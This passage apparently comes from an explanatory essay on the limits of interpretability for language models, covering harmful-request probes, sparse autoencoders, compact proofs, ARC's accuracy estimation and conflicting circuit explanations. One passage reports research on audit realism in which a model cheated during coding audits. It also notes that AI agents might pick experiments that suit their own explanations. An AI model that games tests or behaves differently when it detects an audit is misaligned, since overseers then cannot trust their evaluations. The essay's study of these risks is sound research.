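The probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do better than the probe, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But no single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

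This is partly because the autoencoder discards information. When the researchers trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its score on the new prompts fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model may also lack a single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find.

The autoencoder did reveal a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such faults about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong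 enough simple method to compare them with.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. It reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

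Smith and colleagues gave autoencoders a lower priority but didn't abandon them. Their team at Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a move away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems on which researchers can measure progress. Nanda, who leads the team, wants researchers to choose tasks that serve as proxies for real safety goals and can be tried on today's models.

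This makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but a tool can be useful even if its users don't understand the model. The probe can detect a harmful request without showing how the model recognised it or what the model will do next. A company that uses the probe learns more about its model but still can't explain the model's answer.

### Proving how often a small model is right

An explanation can also support a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn the explanation into a program that calculates a minimum for that performance. A more accurate explanation should give a higher guaranteed minimum, and a simpler one should need less calculation.

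*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers that had each learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. By studying the weights, the researchers found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller whole number. If the inputs are 5, 9, 3 and 10, then 10 gets about 77% of the attention and 9 gets about 22%, so the model answers 10.

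There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. One can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all, which requires no understanding. The researchers used what they had learned to write shorter proofs. For example, to show that a model picks 10 from (10, 3, 7, 5), it is enough to show that it does so for simpler sequences such as (10, 3, 3, 5) and (10, 7, 7, 5), which contain only one number besides the largest and the last. Many different inputs reduce to the same simple sequences, so there is much less to check. These are three of their 102 proof strategies, with results averaged over all the models:

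| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule that attention rises with the size of a number | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and its accuracy guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third relies on more of the explanation but guarantees only 70.2% accuracy. The model's actual accuracy is 99.92%, so the gap reflects how much the short explanation leaves out.

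A proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors of 0.01 each. If they are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1. Unless someone can prove that they cancel, the proof must allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues found that such allowances could grow to many times the real error, and some of their short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Their models had only one layer, and the problem would probably be worse in models with many layers.

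Until recently, researchers also had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how they could in principle derive one from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a related test that doesn't require a worst-case guarantee. Researchers must estimate a model's accuracy from its weights at least as well as random testing would with the same computing power. ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this test to models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a model with ten weights and two inputs, the researchers calculated the error rate, about one in 13,000, with a handful of operations. They also used their explanation to build a perfect version by hand. Its two neurons end up computing max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), as in the difference network.

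ARC thinks it more or less understands a model with 32 weights. It has not managed this for one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. But most of the other neurons had too many connections to separate, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the model's accuracy well.

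ARC has made more progress with networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for them, but it has good guarantees only before training. The method would be most valuable for estimating the chance of rare failures, which random testing seldom reveals.

Nobody can do anything like this for a leading language model. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems but can't calculate that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations very likely exist for everything such models do, but that finding them will more likely than not be much harder than training the models.

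### Several explanations that fit one network

The counting network and the difference network do the same task in different ways. A single network can also have several conflicting explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

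Researchers found many circuits in a network that could each produce every correct answer on its own. For a given circuit, they found more than one consistent way to interpret the neurons as logical steps. They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Both algorithms they tested passed perfectly, meaning that changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching activations. Each algorithm also fitted the network in several places.

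Explanations can be compatible if they describe a system at different levels of detail. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as machines that move between a limited number of states. Others might describe the same networks as circuits. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail and the behaviour fixed, so their explanations conflict.

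They suggest that researchers could accept this and ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. That seems reasonable for many purposes, but not for every repair. If two circuits can each produce a dangerous behaviour, a team that finds and removes one may think it has solved the problem while the other can still produce the behaviour. Passing one of the usual tests for a circuit therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

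### Inputs that nobody studied

An explanation may depend on which inputs researchers choose to study. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reviews evidence that the circuit they find can change substantially when they replace their examples with others that mean the same thing. In one study of transformers, rewording the prompts was enough to change the circuit this much. Explanations can also look faithful on the inputs researchers used to find them but fail on others.

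testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this about Goodfire's November study of neurons. The forum post argues that a theory should predict what happens in new situations, and that the texts behind Goodfire's conclusions therefore matter a great deal. It proposes testing the descriptions on nonsense, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, on rare tokens that make models behave strangely, on system prompts, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description such as "Colorado" could work well on ordinary text and fail on all of these. People looking for dangerous behaviour often care most about unusual inputs.

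Audits have the same weakness if the model can tell them from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to distinguish an AI auditor's conversations from real ones. The score was only 4.6%, but it rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and code. Reassuringly, the model cheated about as often in the more realistic audits, though those audits were still fairly easy to recognise.

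Creators who say they understand a model should specify which inputs their claim covers. For example, others can check the claim "We can predict how this model adds two-digit numbers." If a claim has no such limit, one strange prompt could refute it, or the creators could dismiss every failure as an exception.

### Knowledge that no single employee has

We would normally say that an airliner's manufacturer knows how the plane works, even though no single engineer understands every part. One team understands the engines and another the hydraulics. Documents specify what each part must do and what it may require from the others. When a part fails, someone can find the person or record that explains why. The knowledge principle allows knowledge to be divided among people and documents in this way.

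However, a manufacturer's knowledge is of little use unless it is organised so that it reaches the people who make the decisions. Several OpenAI employees had worried about flattery before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Trained networks are also harder to divide among specialists than aircraft, because aircraft designers choose the parts and try to limit how they affect one another, while nobody designed the boundaries inside a trained network. If 100 specialists each learned everything about 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, about 99% of the possible connections would run between neurons assigned to different people. Grouping related neurons would help, but somebody would still have to understand how the groups interact.

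A company can know how its language model works even if no employee knows all of it. To do so, it must be able to pick a behaviour that matters, find the people who understand the parts involved, and use their combined knowledge to make a prediction or a repair that works. Companies can do this for much of the training process but rarely for the trained model.

### Explanations that AI systems write

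AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories and run many of the experiments on trained models. AI agents ran the experiments behind Goodfire's neuron descriptions, and other AI models scored the descriptions. Anthropic's A3 agent corrects safety failures in language models with minimal human intervention. A company could soon have a detailed account of its model that no person has read in full.

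Suppose AI agents describe all 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and the developer's staff check 300 randomly chosen descriptions and find no mistakes. The staff could then be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the descriptions are wrong. But almost 4,600 could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. That may be acceptable for a general picture of the model. If a dangerous behaviour depends on a few dozen neurons, though, all of their descriptions could be wrong without the sample revealing it.

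Sampling also assumes that people can recognise mistakes. An AI system might write a wrong description that sounds right and fits the examples it supplies. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with this by relying on the measured results of editing the prompts, which are valid whichever agent proposed the edit, instead of trusting their agents' explanations. Each investigation cost only about $1 to $2, so people could repeat many of them. They would still need to check that the agents weren't choosing only the experiments that suited their explanations.

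We say that an aircraft engineer knows how strong a wing is even if the engineer relied on a colleague's calculations, and the software that performed them, without checking either. Similarly, an AI-written description can count as part of the creators' knowledge if it predicts new cases that its writer did not choose, and if people can find and use it when they need it. Spot checks of how plausible the descriptions sound would not be enough. A company with a million unread descriptions that passed such checks may not know what they say.

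ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a plan for explanations that could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate, for example, how often the model will do something catastrophic. If this worked, the creators could know with better evidence than testing could provide that their model was very unlikely to fail, but they could hardly claim to know how it worked.

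### The tests applied to three systems

If a credit scorecard gives 12 points to applicants aged 30 to 39 and the lender cuts this to 10, everyone in that age group loses exactly two points and nobody else's score changes. A short rule list is about as easy to check. But a scorecard can still treat a group unfairly, for instance if postcode stands in for race, and no proof about the scorecard can guarantee that borrowers will repay.

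For image classifiers, researchers can often prove that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label, which is much less than a guarantee for all pictures. For a frontier language model, most of the evidence comes from smaller open models, so the last column may be too generous or too harsh:

| Test | Credit scorecard | Image classifier | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
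| Predict new outputs | Anyone can add up the points | Researchers can predict how some neurons respond, mainly to pictures like those they studied | Reading activations did not improve on reading the conversation |
| Change one behaviour | Change one entry and list everyone it affects | Change some neurons, then retest on many kinds of picture | Steering can work, but nobody can list all its side effects |
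| Find a hidden fault | Read the card and compare results across groups | Plant a misleading cue in the training pictures and see whether auditors find it | The best tool found planted faults in 58% of attempts on an open model |
| Prove a bound | Exact for scores, impossible for future repayments | Possible for small changes to one picture | Nobody has a useful one |
| Whose knowledge | One analyst can know the whole card | A team can divide the work, but its circuits may change with the examples | Many people and AI systems hold pieces that nobody can yet combine |
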